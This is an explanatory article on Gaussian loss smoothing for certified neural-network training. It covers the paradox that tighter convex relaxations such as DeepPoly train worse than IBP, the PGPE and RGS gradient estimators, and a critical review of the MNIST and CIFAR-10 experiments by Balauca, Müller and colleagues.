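# Gaussian loss smoothing for certified training: the work of Mark Niklas Müller and coauthors on the paradox of certified training

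## Certified training and why tighter bounds made it worse

Gaussian loss smoothing is a technique for training neural networks to be provably robust to small input changes. Such training relies on computed bounds on a network's outputs. Training with tighter, more accurate bounds has often produced networks with less provable robustness than training with looser ones, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) proposed Gaussian loss smoothing as a remedy in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*.

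Stefan Balauca, of INSAIT at Sofia University, is the first author. His five coauthors, Mark Niklas Müller, Yuhao Mao, Maximilian Baader, Marc Fischer and Martin Vechev, were at ETH Zurich. They posted the paper on 11 March 2024, revised it on 25 June, and revised it again under its present title on 10 October. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published the journal version in 2025.

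Müller had already spent several years working on both proving networks robust and training them so that proofs succeed. The SRI Lab, Vechev's group at ETH, lists his doctorate there as running from January 2021 to April 2024. He is now chief technology officer of LogicStar AI, a company working on automated bug fixing. He co-wrote PRIMA and MN-BaB, two programs that try to verify trained networks. MN-BaB splits a hard case into many easier ones, and Balauca and colleagues use it to certify their networks. He was also joint first author of the training method SABR and second author of its successor, TAPS. Both methods build on the crude bounds at the centre of the paradox.

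### What certified training minimises

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. It is locally robust at an input x, for a perturbation size ε, if the correct class scores highest at every input x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a common choice is ε = 0.3 with pixel values between 0 and 1, so an adversary may change every pixel at once by up to 30% of its range.

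Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zₜ)), where zₜ is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the other classes. The loss is small when the correct class leads by a wide margin. Training for robustness aims instead at the worst-case loss, the largest value that this expression takes anywhere in the allowed region around x:

minimise over the weights θ the average of max L(f_θ(x′), t), with x′ ranging over the region.

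Computing that inner maximum exactly is NP-complete, so practical methods approximate it. Adversarial training approximates it from below. It uses a gradient-based attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), to search the region for an input with high loss, then trains the network on that input. The attack may miss inputs with higher loss. Certified training approximates the maximum from above by computing a provable upper bound on the loss over the region and minimising that bound.

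Adversarial and certified training give very different networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021 preprint, published in TMLR in 2022), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained a small convolutional MNIST network with PGD at ε = 0.3. It withstood the attack on 91.0% of test images, but their best bounding method could certify only 11.9%. With certified training, the same architecture reached a certified accuracy between 69.8% and 86.8%, depending on the bounds.

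Certified training lowers natural accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. If the bound overstates the worst-case loss, the network is trained to meet a stricter requirement than the real one and loses capacity. This is the main reason to expect tighter bounds to help.

### The relaxations

Most of these networks alternate affine layers (weighted sums plus a constant) with ReLUs, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. The ReLUs make bounding difficult. If a neuron's input v lies in a range [l, u] entirely above or below zero, its ReLU is linear over that range. If the range straddles zero, the ReLU is called "unstable" and its graph has a kink. A convex relaxation replaces the graph with a simpler convex shape that contains it.

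Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. An affine layer with weights W and constant b maps the midpoint of the range to W(l+u)/2 + b and the half-width to |W|(u−l)/2. A ReLU maps [l, u] to [max(l,0), max(u,0)]. IBP takes about as little compute as bounding can, but it discards all information about how neurons depend on one another. The hBox relaxation gives provably tighter bounds than IBP because it keeps affine layers and stable ReLUs as exact equations and uses the interval [0, u] only for unstable ReLUs.

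DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is u(v−l)/(u−l). The lower line is λv, where λ is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lines. DeepPoly then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until every bound is a linear function of the network's input. The related method DeepZ uses the same upper line and a lower line parallel to it. CROWN-IBP takes the ranges [l, u] inside the network from IBP and applies DeepPoly only to the final output, so its computation time grows linearly with depth, while DeepPoly's grows quadratically.

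A single neuron is enough to show the difference between IBP and DeepPoly. Balauca and colleagues take the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x anywhere in [−1, 1] and one adjustable weight w. The ReLU's input then ranges over [−1+w, 1+w], and for w between −1 and 1 the ReLU is unstable. IBP bounds its output by 0 and 1+w, so the lower bound on y is 1 whatever the value of w. For DeepPoly, the area between the lines is 1+w with lower slope 0 and 1−w with lower slope 1. The two areas are equal at w = 0, and there the choice of slope switches:

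- for w ≤ 0, the lower line is 0 and the bound on y is 1;
- for w > 0, the lower line is v itself, whose smallest value is −1+w, and the bound on y is w.

As w rises through zero, the bound drops from 1 to roughly 0, then climbs back to 1 at w = 1. The true minimum of y is 1 throughout, so in this tiny network the "loose" relaxation is exact and the "tight" one is off by as much as 1.

DeepPoly's bounds are tighter than IBP's once neurons interact. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same neuron, ReLU(x + w), and subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0. At w = 0.5, IBP bounds each copy separately to [0, 1.5], so its lower bound on the difference is −1.5. DeepPoly bounds one copy below by v and the other above by 0.75(v + 0.5), where v = x + w. Because both bounds use the same v, most of it cancels, and the lower bound on the difference is −0.5.

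### The paradox in numbers

For most pairs of relaxations, nobody can prove that one is always tighter, as the single-neuron example suggests for DeepPoly and IBP. Jovanović and colleagues therefore measured tightness empirically. They tried to certify the test images on a fixed network at 100 perturbation sizes ε, then computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. For a normally trained MNIST network, with ε running from 0 to 0.07 and accuracy in per cent, certifying every image at every ε would give a score of 7. They then trained the same architecture from scratch with each relaxation and certified it at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used in training.

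| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The ordering is almost exactly reversed, though the pattern is less clear in other experiments. On a fully connected MNIST network, hBox did worst, at 57.0% against 74.0% for IBP. On a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, CROWN-IBP slightly beat IBP, 41.1% to 40.4%. But no tight relaxation beat IBP consistently across four datasets.

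The same paper proves that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy attainable with it, over all possible weights, is at least as high. This holds because, at the best weights for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies every input that the looser one does. A perfect optimiser of certified accuracy could therefore never lose by switching from IBP to hBox. In practice, switching lost three points on the convolutional network and seventeen on the fully connected one, so gradient descent failed to reach hBox weights at least as good as IBP's, even though they exist. The theorem does not apply to DeepPoly, which is not strictly tighter than IBP, though it seems reasonable to suspect the same failure there.

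The paradox also depends on the size of the perturbation, ε. In 2021 Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared IBP with CROWN-IBP and CAP, a method equivalent to DeepZ, over a range of ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their smaller network reached a certified accuracy of 51.50% with CAP, 49.85% with CROWN-IBP and 44.61% with IBP at ε = 2/255. At 8/255 IBP was best with 29.05%, followed by CAP with 26.98% and CROWN-IBP with 24.63%. They found a similar crossover on MNIST. So tight relaxations can give better results than IBP with ordinary gradient training when perturbations are small, and the paradox mostly concerns large perturbations, the only ones Jovanović and colleagues tested.

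The most successful certified training methods still use IBP but reduce its errors by other means. *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2023) introduced SABR, which propagates intervals for a small, carefully chosen part of the allowed region instead of the whole. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which applies IBP to the first part of the network and a PGD attack to the rest, so that IBP's overestimate roughly cancels the attack's underestimate. STAPS starts TAPS from SABR's small region. MTL-IBP, by a different group, minimises a weighted sum of an adversarial loss and the IBP loss. None of these methods minimises a true upper bound, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a verifier such as MN-BaB checks the finished network separately.

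### Jumps and high degrees

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the optimisation difficulty to two properties of the bounds as functions of the network's weights. One is discontinuity. In the single-neuron example, suppose training minimises the DeepPoly bound, starting from w = 0.5. The slope is 1, so gradient descent lowers w and the bound falls towards 0. When a step takes w below 0, the bound jumps back to 1. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent cannot move w back.

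Such a jump can occur with DeepPoly wherever some neuron's range has u = −l, and with hBox wherever l = 0, as in the example of the two subtracted copies. Just below w = 1, both ReLUs are unstable and the lower bound on their difference is close to −2. At w = 1 they become stable, hBox treats them as exact and identical, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP's bound is loose but stays at −2 throughout. Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and DeepZ are continuous in the weights for every network.

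The other property is sensitivity. To define it, they shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as functions of δ. These functions are ratios of polynomials, and the sensitivity is their highest possible degree. IBP and hBox have sensitivity 1, so their bounds are piecewise linear in δ.

For CROWN, the degree multiplies from layer to layer. The first affine layer gives degree 1. The slope of the first ReLU's upper line, u/(u−l), also depends on δ, which raises the degree to 2. The next affine layer sums M such fractions with different denominators, where M is the layer width, which raises the degree to 2M. Every later pair of a ReLU and an affine layer multiplies it by 3M. With L layers, counting affine and ReLU layers separately, there are B = ⌊L/2⌋ − 1 such pairs, and the degree is at most 2·3^B·M^(B+1). Five layers of width 100 give B = 1 and a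 degree of up to 60,000. For CROWN-IBP, whose inner ranges come from IBP, the corresponding formula gives 20,100.

These are worst-case upper limits. They cover changes to the first layer only and ignore the coefficients, which could make most of the high-order terms negligible. A high degree makes a landscape full of poor local minima possible but not certain. Still, when Jovanović and colleagues plotted the bounds of a trained five-layer MNIST network against δ, the hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP bounds jumped where expected from their analysis, most often with CROWN.

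The two properties explain the accuracy figures only roughly. Every relaxation that did worse than IBP on the convolutional network has at least one of them. But CROWN, which has both, matched DeepZ on that network, although DeepZ has only high sensitivity. On the fully connected network, hBox did about as badly as CROWN, although its only fault is its jumps.

In a more controlled experiment in the same paper, Jovanović and colleagues isolated the effect of discontinuity by loosening IBP. They widened each ReLU's input range, by a constant amount in one version and by an amount that jumps as the weights change in the others. At a maximum widening of 2, the constant version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps, which is also slightly tighter, reached 78.3%. A version with 300 times as many jumps and about the same tightness reached only 24.9%. Discontinuity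 alone can therefore ruin training, but a little of it is worth accepting for tighter bounds.

They also tried to repair the relaxations. They generated every sound combination of simple upper and lower lines for a ReLU, discarded the dominated ones, and added variants that switch softly between lines or take inner ranges from IBP. Repairing one property tended to damage another. For instance, setting DeepPoly's lower slope to 1 for all unstable neurons removes the jump at u = −l but creates one at u = 0. Extending the same line to inactive neurons removes that jump too, but makes the relaxation much looser. None of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP on the two MNIST networks tested.

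### The smoothness of the loss

Lee and colleagues explained the paradox differently. They measured how much the loss varies along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changes between training steps. Certified training usually increases ε from zero to its target. On CIFAR-10 with a target of 8/255, CAP and CROWN-IBP began with a lower loss than IBP, as expected from their tighter bounds, but ended with a higher error. Their losses varied strongly during training, while IBP's stayed smooth. Lee and colleagues conclude that training with tight bounds settles early on weights that suit small perturbations and cannot move far enough to find weights that suit large ones.

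Their theory relies on each of these methods bounding an output by a linear function of the input, gᵀx′ + b. They show that the change in the loss gradient between two sets of weights is at most a sum whose main terms depend on how quickly g changes with the weights. For IBP, g is zero, so those terms vanish. The result assumes, among other things, that the gradient of b and the network's output probabilities are Lipschitz continuous in the weights, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights.

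Jovanović and colleagues object to that assumption. The bounds of hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP are discontinuous and so violate it, which means the theorem cannot explain the paradox for most of the relaxations that show it. This is a valid objection to the theorem, but it does not affect the measurements. It also does not apply to CAP, which uses the continuous DeepZ relaxation.

Lee and colleagues also built a variant of CROWN-IBP that did better than the failed repairs would suggest. It adjusts the lower slopes for each input with one gradient step, which tightens the bound and tends to set more slopes to zero, making the loss smoother. It certified more inputs than IBP in every setting they tried, though at large perturbations the lead was often small, such as 30.30% against 29.05% on the smaller CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The baselines were their own reimplementations. Even so, it seems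 possible for a relaxation to be both tighter than IBP and easier to train with, though hard to find one by choosing fixed lines for the ReLU.

Balauca and colleagues kept the relaxations but changed the loss, averaging it over random changes to the weights. The first version of their paper relied only on Jovanović and colleagues and named two obstacles, discontinuity and sensitivity. The October 2024 revision added a third, non-smoothness, and credited it to Lee and colleagues. However, the revision uses Lipschitz continuity instead of the measured variation of the loss, and a discontinuous function cannot be Lipschitz continuous. The paper studies IBP, hBox, CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly. All but IBP are discontinuous, so for them non-smoothness follows from discontinuity. Non-smoothness would have been a separate issue for DeepZ, which the paper does not include.

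## How to smooth the training loss and estimate its gradient

Let L(θ) be the upper bound that certified training minimises, as a function of the weights θ. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces it with

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + η)], where the noise η has the distribution N(0, σ²I).

Each weight gets an independent random change, typically of about size σ, and L_σ is the average loss over all such changes. Lei, Pong and colleagues, who study the same operation for general functions, describe it as convolution with a Gaussian kernel. Blurring a photograph is a similar average, taken over nearby pixels instead of nearby weight values.

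Smoothing does not change the relaxation. Each value L(θ + η) is a valid upper bound for a slightly different network, so their average is not a valid upper bound for the network with weights θ. A verifier still provides the final guarantee by checking the trained network without noise.

Despite the similar name, Gaussian loss smoothing differs from randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input at prediction time, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee of randomized smoothing applies to this vote and holds only with high probability. Campbell (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, lists the computation required for many evaluations per input as a drawback of such methods. Gaussian loss smoothing adds noise to the weights, only during training, and produces an ordinary network that needs one evaluation per prediction.

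### One neuron

The effect is easiest to see in the one-neuron network described earlier, whose DeepPoly lower bound is 1 for w ≤ 0 and w for w > 0. With noise, w + η is negative with probability Φ(−w/σ), in which case the bound is 1. Otherwise the bound is w + η. Together these cases give the smoothed bound

Φ(−w/σ) + wΦ(w/σ) + σφ(w/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. At w = 0 and σ = 0.5, this comes to 0.5 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.70, and the curve passes through that value without a jump.

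Without smoothing, gradient descent on this bound steps over the edge at w = 0 and gets stuck on the flat stretch beyond it. The smoothed bound has the slope

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ.

With σ = 0.5, the slope is positive above w ≈ 0.26 and negative below it, so gradient descent approaches 0.26 from either side. At w = −1, where the original bound is flat, the slope is −0.085, so gradient descent still increases w. At w = −2, the slope is only about −0.0002, because smoothing has little effect more than a few σ from the jump.

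The original bound gets lower the closer w comes to zero from above, so the best place to stop is just above zero. How close the smoothed minimum comes depends on σ:

| σ | Smoothed bound is lowest at | Original bound there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | w ≈ 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | w ≈ 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | w ≈ −0.30 | 1 |

With σ = 1, the minimum of the smoothed bound has moved to the wrong side of the jump. Gradient descent that minimises the smoothed bound would therefore end on the flat stretch, where the original bound is 1.

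### Theorem 3.1

The main theoretical result of Balauca and colleagues, Theorem 3.1, covers any loss that grows slowly enough for |L(θ)|·exp(−|θ|^(2−δ)) to stay bounded for some δ between 0 and 2. The Gaussian density falls off like exp(−|η|²/2σ²), which outweighs any growth that the condition allows, so the average L_σ is finite. Certified losses should meet the condition easily. The lines that enclose each ReLU have slopes between 0 and 1, so the bounds grow at most polynomially in the weights.

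Under this condition, the theorem asserts three things:

- L_σ is continuous and infinitely differentiable.
- If the weights stay in a bounded region, L_σ is Lipschitz continuous there.
- Any local minimum is less sharp under L_σ than under L.

The proof of differentiability moves the derivative from the loss, which may not have one, to the Gaussian density, which always does. This gives

∇L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + η)·η]/σ².

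The right-hand side contains only values of the loss, so it exists even if L jumps. Repeating the step gives the higher derivatives. (The paper's first version has a stray minus sign in this formula, which does not affect the argument.)

Lipschitz continuity follows because a continuous derivative is bounded on a closed and bounded region. But the bound may be very large. Smoothing turns a jump of height J into a slope of up to J/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4J/σ, so with σ = 0.001 a jump of height 1 becomes a slope of about 400. The theorem holds for every positive σ, so it cannot show that a particular σ makes training easier.

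The part about sharpness is the weakest. Balauca and colleagues define the sharpness of a local minimum w* as the largest value of |f(w) − f(w*)| in the largest neighbourhood of w* that contains no other local minimum. They use it to measure how bad a local minimum is, and so to connect smoothing with sensitivity. In their proof, they consider only a single weight, assume that σ is small, and ignore the loss outside the minimum's neighbourhood, but they don't state these restrictions in the theorem.

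Without them, the claim is false. For example, the loss w² + 1 − cos(2πw), for w between −3 and 3, is a wide bowl with ripples. It has its lowest point at w = 0 and six other local minima, close to ±1, ±2 and ±3. The neighbourhood of 0 ends at the nearest of these, so the sharpness of the minimum at 0 is about 2.3. Smoothing adds the constant σ² to the loss and multiplies the cosine by exp(−2π²σ²), which is 0.007 for σ = 0.5. The ripples practically disappear, leaving w = 0 as the only minimum. Its neighbourhood is now the whole bowl, so its sharpness rises to 9.

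In this example, smoothing lets gradient descent reach the best point from any start. But the definition of sharpness does not distinguish a narrow trap from a wide basin that leads to a good solution. So although the theorem proves that smoothing removes discontinuity, it gives little support for the claim about sensitivity, which depends mostly on plots and training results.

### PGPE: a gradient from loss values

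L_σ is an average over every possible change to thousands of weights, so nobody can compute it exactly. Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient by sampling, using two existing algorithms. The first version of their paper used only policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), which Sehnke and colleagues published in 2010. PGPE comes from reinforcement learning, where it randomly changes the parameters of an agent's policy instead of the agent's individual actions.

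PGPE is a zeroth-order method, which means that it uses values of the loss but no derivatives. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 random perturbations η₁, …, η₁₂₈ from N(0, σ²I).
2. For each perturbation, compute the certified loss twice, once with weights θ + ηᵢ and once with weights θ − ηᵢ.
3. Take the difference dᵢ = L(θ + ηᵢ) − L(θ − ηᵢ).
4. Average ηᵢdᵢ/(2σ²) over the 128 pairs to estimate the gradient.
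5. Move θ a short way against the estimate, and update σ.

On average, the estimate equals the gradient of L_σ. This follows from the formula in the proof above, because η and −η are equally likely. Subtracting one loss from the other also cancels whatever they have in common, which makes the estimate less noisy.

A single pair from the one-neuron example shows how the method detects a jump. Let w = 0, σ = 0.5 and the perturbation be 0.3. The bound is 0.3 at w = 0.3 and 1 at w = −0.3, so the difference is −0.7 and the pair's estimate is 0.3 × (−0.7)/0.5 = −0.42. Gradient descent therefore increases w, moving it away from the edge. The average estimate over all pairs is −0.30, which is the slope of the smoothed bound at w = 0.

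Each update of σ during training compares each pair's average loss with the average over all pairs. σ, and with it the amount of smoothing, grows if the larger perturbations tend to have below-average losses and shrinks if the smaller ones do.

Because PGPE needs no derivatives, it can train with bounds that have no usable gradient. Balauca and colleagues tried this with α-CROWN, a variant of DeepPoly that chooses the lower slope of each unstable ReLU by optimisation. They start every slope at 0.5 and take one optimisation step of size 0.5, which sets each slope to either 0 or 1. The resulting bounds are tighter than those of standard DeepPoly and take about twice as much computation.

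The main weakness is the small number of samples. The estimate is a combination of the 128 random perturbations, so it lies in a 128-dimensional subspace. CNN3, the small convolutional network in most of the PGPE experiments, has about 5,200 weights on MNIST, so covering all directions would take about 10,400 loss evaluations per step instead of 256. If the loss were exactly linear around θ, only about 2% of the estimate's squared length would lie along the true gradient. The rest would point in random directions and cancel out only over many steps. This noise slows training, and the number of samples also affects the final network's accuracy.

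To save time, Balauca and colleagues start PGPE from a network they have already trained with PGD, and initially set σ to 0.001. They then train for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data, with batches of 512 images on MNIST and 128 on CIFAR-10. The learning rate starts at 0.0003 and falls by a factor of 0.4 after epochs 110 and 130. They raise ε gradually over the first 50 epochs only in the experiments with large input perturbations.

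### RGS: an average of ordinary gradients

A revision of the paper added randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), a much cheaper first-order method, which means that it uses gradients of the loss. It draws n perturbations, computes the ordinary gradient by backpropagation at each perturbed set of weights, and averages the results:

∇L_σ(θ) ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(θ + ηᵢ).

Balauca and colleagues use n = 2, citing a 2012 paper by Duchi and colleagues in which so few samples worked well in practice. RGS does not adjust σ by itself, so they start it at 0.001 and multiply it by 0.4 each of the two times they lower the learning rate, which leaves it at 0.00016. In the October 2024 revision, they keep the other settings, including the initial weights, the same as for standard gradient training unless they state otherwise.

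For a continuous loss with bounded slopes, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, so RGS estimates the true gradient of L_σ. This applies to IBP as long as the weights stay bounded. It does not apply to losses with jumps, for which Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the smoothed gradient.

They do not work this out for their own one-neuron example, but the calculation is short. The original bound has slope 0 for w < 0 and slope 1 for w > 0. At w = 0, half of the perturbed weights land on each side, so the averaged gradient is +0.5. The true slope of the smoothed bound, with σ = 0.5, is

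Φ(0) − φ(0)/σ = 0.5 − 0.80 = −0.30.

RGS gets the sign wrong and pushes w down over the edge, while PGPE pushes it up. The two results differ by the term −φ(0)/σ, which comes entirely from the jump. No individual gradient contains information about the jump, so more samples do not help.

The error in this example also occurs away from w = 0. The averaged gradient is Φ(w/σ), which is positive for every w, so RGS keeps lowering w, though more and more slowly, and never settles near the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent stops once w is below zero.

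Balauca and colleagues explain in an appendix that when a loss is the sum of a step function and a continuous function, RGS minimises only the smoothed continuous part, because the step function has zero gradient except at its jumps. They argue that RGS can still find a good solution if the minima of the continuous part lie close to those of the whole loss. This condition fails in the one-neuron example, where the continuous part, max(w, 0), is lowest anywhere below zero, while the whole bound is lowest just above zero.

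With several weights, such a split may not exist. Their example is the function x₁·sign(x₂), two tilted planes with a jump along x₂ = 0. Its gradient is (sign(x₂), 0), and averaging gives (2Φ(x₂/σ) − 1, 0). No function has this as its gradient, because the first component changes with x₂ although the second is always zero. RGS therefore isn't minimising any fixed loss here, and where it ends up depends on its starting point and path. The true smoothed function, x₁(2Φ(x₂/σ) − 1), has a slope in the x₂ direction, and PGPE would estimate that slope.

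When RGS works well with DeepPoly, the reason could be reduced sensitivity, because RGS averages gradients that vary quickly from one set of weights to the next. RGS doesn't follow the smoothed loss across the jumps, so that can't explain its success. Success with PGPE is better evidence that smoothing away the discontinuities matters, but PGPE also reduces sensitivity, so its results don't separate the two effects.

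### How much noise to add

Balauca and colleagues also use step functions to explain the choice of σ. After smoothing, each jump contributes to the slope within a few σ on either side, in proportion to its height. A narrow dip is a downward jump followed by an upward one. If the two are much closer together than σ, their contributions nearly cancel, and a larger jump nearby can outweigh what is left. Narrow and shallow minima therefore tend to disappear first as σ grows, and with very large σ the whole function becomes flat. The aim is a σ that removes the narrow minima but leaves the wide ones close to their original positions, though this analysis does not give a formula for it.

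A second toy function in the paper has a bad local minimum between −1.5 and 0. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 leaves that minimum in place, and σ = 0.5 removes it. With σ = 1, the smoothed function's lowest point is far from the original function's.

They plotted the loss of a real network, a PGD-trained CNN3, along the direction of its DeepPoly gradient, estimating each smoothed value from 128 samples. Without smoothing, the DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP losses were jagged and discontinuous, while the IBP loss was smooth. With σ = 10⁻⁶, a local minimum in the DeepPoly loss became slightly shallower but remained. With σ = 5·10⁻⁵, it disappeared, and both losses became much smoother. With σ = 5·10⁻⁴, the losses were almost flat, which they interpreted as too much smoothing.

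Much larger values of σ worked best in training. Over 50 epochs, PGPE performed about equally well with any initial σ between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and worse outside that range. Even 10⁻³ is 20 times the value that looked best in the plots, and twice the value at which the loss looked too flat. RGS also starts at 10⁻³, and its final σ is still about three times the value that looked best. In another set of plots, with only 32 samples, the estimated loss became noisier as σ increased, which makes the success of large values more surprising.

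The October 2024 revision reports both findings but does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the plots follow a single direction from a single set of weights, whereas training moves the weights much further. A loss that looks flat across one small minimum may still slope clearly over longer distances, and a larger σ could help the optimiser follow that slope. The plotted network was also trained with PGD, and the landscape may change during certified training. PGPE can also correct a poor initial σ, although that would not explain why RGS starts from the same value. The plots show that noise in the weights can remove jumps and small minima from the loss, but they are a poor guide to how much noise to use in training.

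## Checking the claim on small networks

If irregular loss surfaces cause the paradox, smoothing the loss should let tight relaxations overtake IBP. Balauca and colleagues tested this mainly on CNN3, which has two convolutional layers with eight channels each and an output layer, for a total of about 5,200 parameters on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10. For each relaxation, they trained one network with ordinary backpropagation on the unsmoothed loss and one with PGPE, which estimates the smoothed loss's gradient from loss values alone. They used one small and one large perturbation size on each dataset and left out hBox on CIFAR-10.

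### A common verifier

Müller and coauthors certified every network with MN-BaB, at the same ε as in training. Jovanović and colleagues had instead certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. A low score under that procedure could mean either that the network is fragile or that it is robust in ways its own relaxation is too loose to prove. Comparing relaxations this way therefore mixes the quality of the trained networks with the quality of the proofs.

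MN-BaB removes most of the second cause because it is a complete verifier, so with enough time it would settle every case. Comparing certified accuracy with adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, shows how much it left unsettled. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. They differ by at most 0.06 percentage points for the networks trained with standard gradients, and by at most 1.25 points for those trained with PGPE, where the largest difference is for DeepPoly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The certified scores are therefore close to the networks' actual robustness.

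### Does the order reverse?

Each cell gives the certified accuracy in per cent, first with standard gradients and then with PGPE. The relaxations run from loosest to tightest.

| Relaxation | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 → 87.02 | 77.23 → 74.00 | 37.69 → 34.09 | 25.72 → 21.75 |
| hBox | 88.18 → 90.57 | 57.86 → 70.52 | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 → 90.23 | 70.55 → 71.95 | 35.75 → 37.51 | 22.66 → 21.40 |
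| DeepPoly | 90.04 → 91.53 | 66.69 → 74.28 | 36.72 → 38.95 | 22.97 → 22.19 |

With standard gradients, IBP comes first in all four settings and also has the highest natural accuracy in each. The paradox therefore persists with a different verifier, so weak proofs alone cannot have caused it. But the paper's introduction overstates the pattern when it describes tighter relaxations as progressively worse, because DeepPoly, the tightest of the four relaxations, comes second in three settings.

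IBP's win at 2/255 is also surprising because Lee and colleagues found CROWN-IBP five points ahead of IBP at that perturbation size. On CNN3, CROWN-IBP is two points behind. Whether the paradox appears at small perturbations seems to depend on the network and the training recipe.

With PGPE, DeepPoly comes first in all four settings. It leads IBP by 4.51 points on MNIST and 4.86 on CIFAR-10 at the small perturbations, but by only 0.28 and 0.44 points at the large ones. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so the smaller leads amount to 28 and 44 images. The choice of test images alone gives a single score at these levels a standard error of about 0.4 points. Retraining with another random seed would add more variation, and none of the paper's tables reports results over several seeds. It's safest to treat DeepPoly and IBP as tied at the large perturbations.

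PGPE moves DeepPoly to the top in certified accuracy, but tightness does not reliably predict how the other relaxations rank. hBox slightly beats CROWN-IBP on MNIST at 0.1. IBP beats CROWN-IBP at both large perturbations, and also beats hBox on MNIST at 0.3. Certified accuracy rises steadily with tightness only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

Much of the reversal also comes from IBP getting worse. On MNIST at 0.1, switching to PGPE lowers IBP by 4.21 points and raises DeepPoly by only 1.49. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both get worse, but DeepPoly ends up ahead because it loses 0.78 points while IBP loses 3.97. MNIST at 0.3 is the only setting where DeepPoly gains more than IBP loses.

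IBP's drop of 3 to 4 points under PGPE can be read in the theory's favour. IBP's loss surface is already continuous and fairly smooth, so it has little to gain from smoothing, and the drop could come from PGPE's noisy gradient estimates. If that noise hurts DeepPoly by the same amount, smoothing must improve DeepPoly's result by 3 to 11 points before subtracting the harm from noise. But the choice of starting weights makes it doubtful that PGPE handicaps both relaxations equally, as this argument requires.

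IBP with standard gradients is the relevant comparison for anyone who wants the most robust network. DeepPoly with PGPE beats it by 0.30 points on MNIST at 0.1, which is again too small a difference to be sure of, and by 1.26 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The CIFAR-10 result is the strongest in the table because natural accuracy also rises, from 48.05% to 54.17%. At the large perturbations, standard IBP is clearly ahead, by 2.95 points on MNIST and 3.53 on CIFAR-10. MN-BaB's unfinished proofs cannot explain these deficits, because even the DeepPoly networks' adversarial accuracy, 74.98% on MNIST and 22.19% on CIFAR-10, is below standard IBP's certified accuracy.

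The introduction to the paper's first version claimed better results than standard IBP "across all settings", but the paper's table contradicted this. In discussing that table, the October 2024 revision correctly limits the advantage over standard gradient training to small perturbations.

Balauca and colleagues suggest that training against large perturbations requires stronger regularisation, which loose bounds provide. This could explain why IBP still beats CROWN-IBP with PGPE on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where CROWN-IBP has higher natural accuracy but lower certified accuracy. It does not explain why DeepPoly with PGPE trails standard IBP there, because too little regularisation should leave natural accuracy high, and DeepPoly's is lower too (31.37% against 34.63%). Poor optimisation seems a likelier cause. Balauca and colleagues list several optimisation problems to explain why PGPE falls short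 of the best existing methods: gradient estimates from few samples, short training schedules, and no tuning of hyperparameters for each setting.

### Different starting points

The PGPE runs start from PGD-trained networks, while the standard runs start from random weights scaled by a method designed for IBP. Balauca and colleagues compare the PGD stage to the warm-up stages of other certified training methods, but the two methods compared in each cell of the table still differ in their starting weights as well as in smoothing. Their schedules also differ, since PGPE ran for 150 epochs on both datasets, while standard training in the earlier versions took 70 epochs on MNIST and 160 on CIFAR-10.

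The main comparison lacks two sets of runs that would separate these effects: standard gradients starting from the PGD-trained network, and PGPE starting from the scaled random weights. It also omits the certified accuracy of the PGD-trained networks themselves, so a reader can't tell how much PGPE added.

Comparing relaxations within PGPE is fairer, since all of them start from PGD-trained weights, but this starting point may still favour DeepPoly. PGD training does nothing to keep interval bounds small, so IBP usually gives very loose bounds on the resulting networks, and IBP training has to change the weights a lot to tighten them. DeepPoly gives tighter bounds on the same weights, so DeepPoly training doesn't have to change them as much. With noisy gradient estimates and a fixed number of epochs, this difference could lower IBP's results by several points for reasons unrelated to the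 smoothness of its loss.

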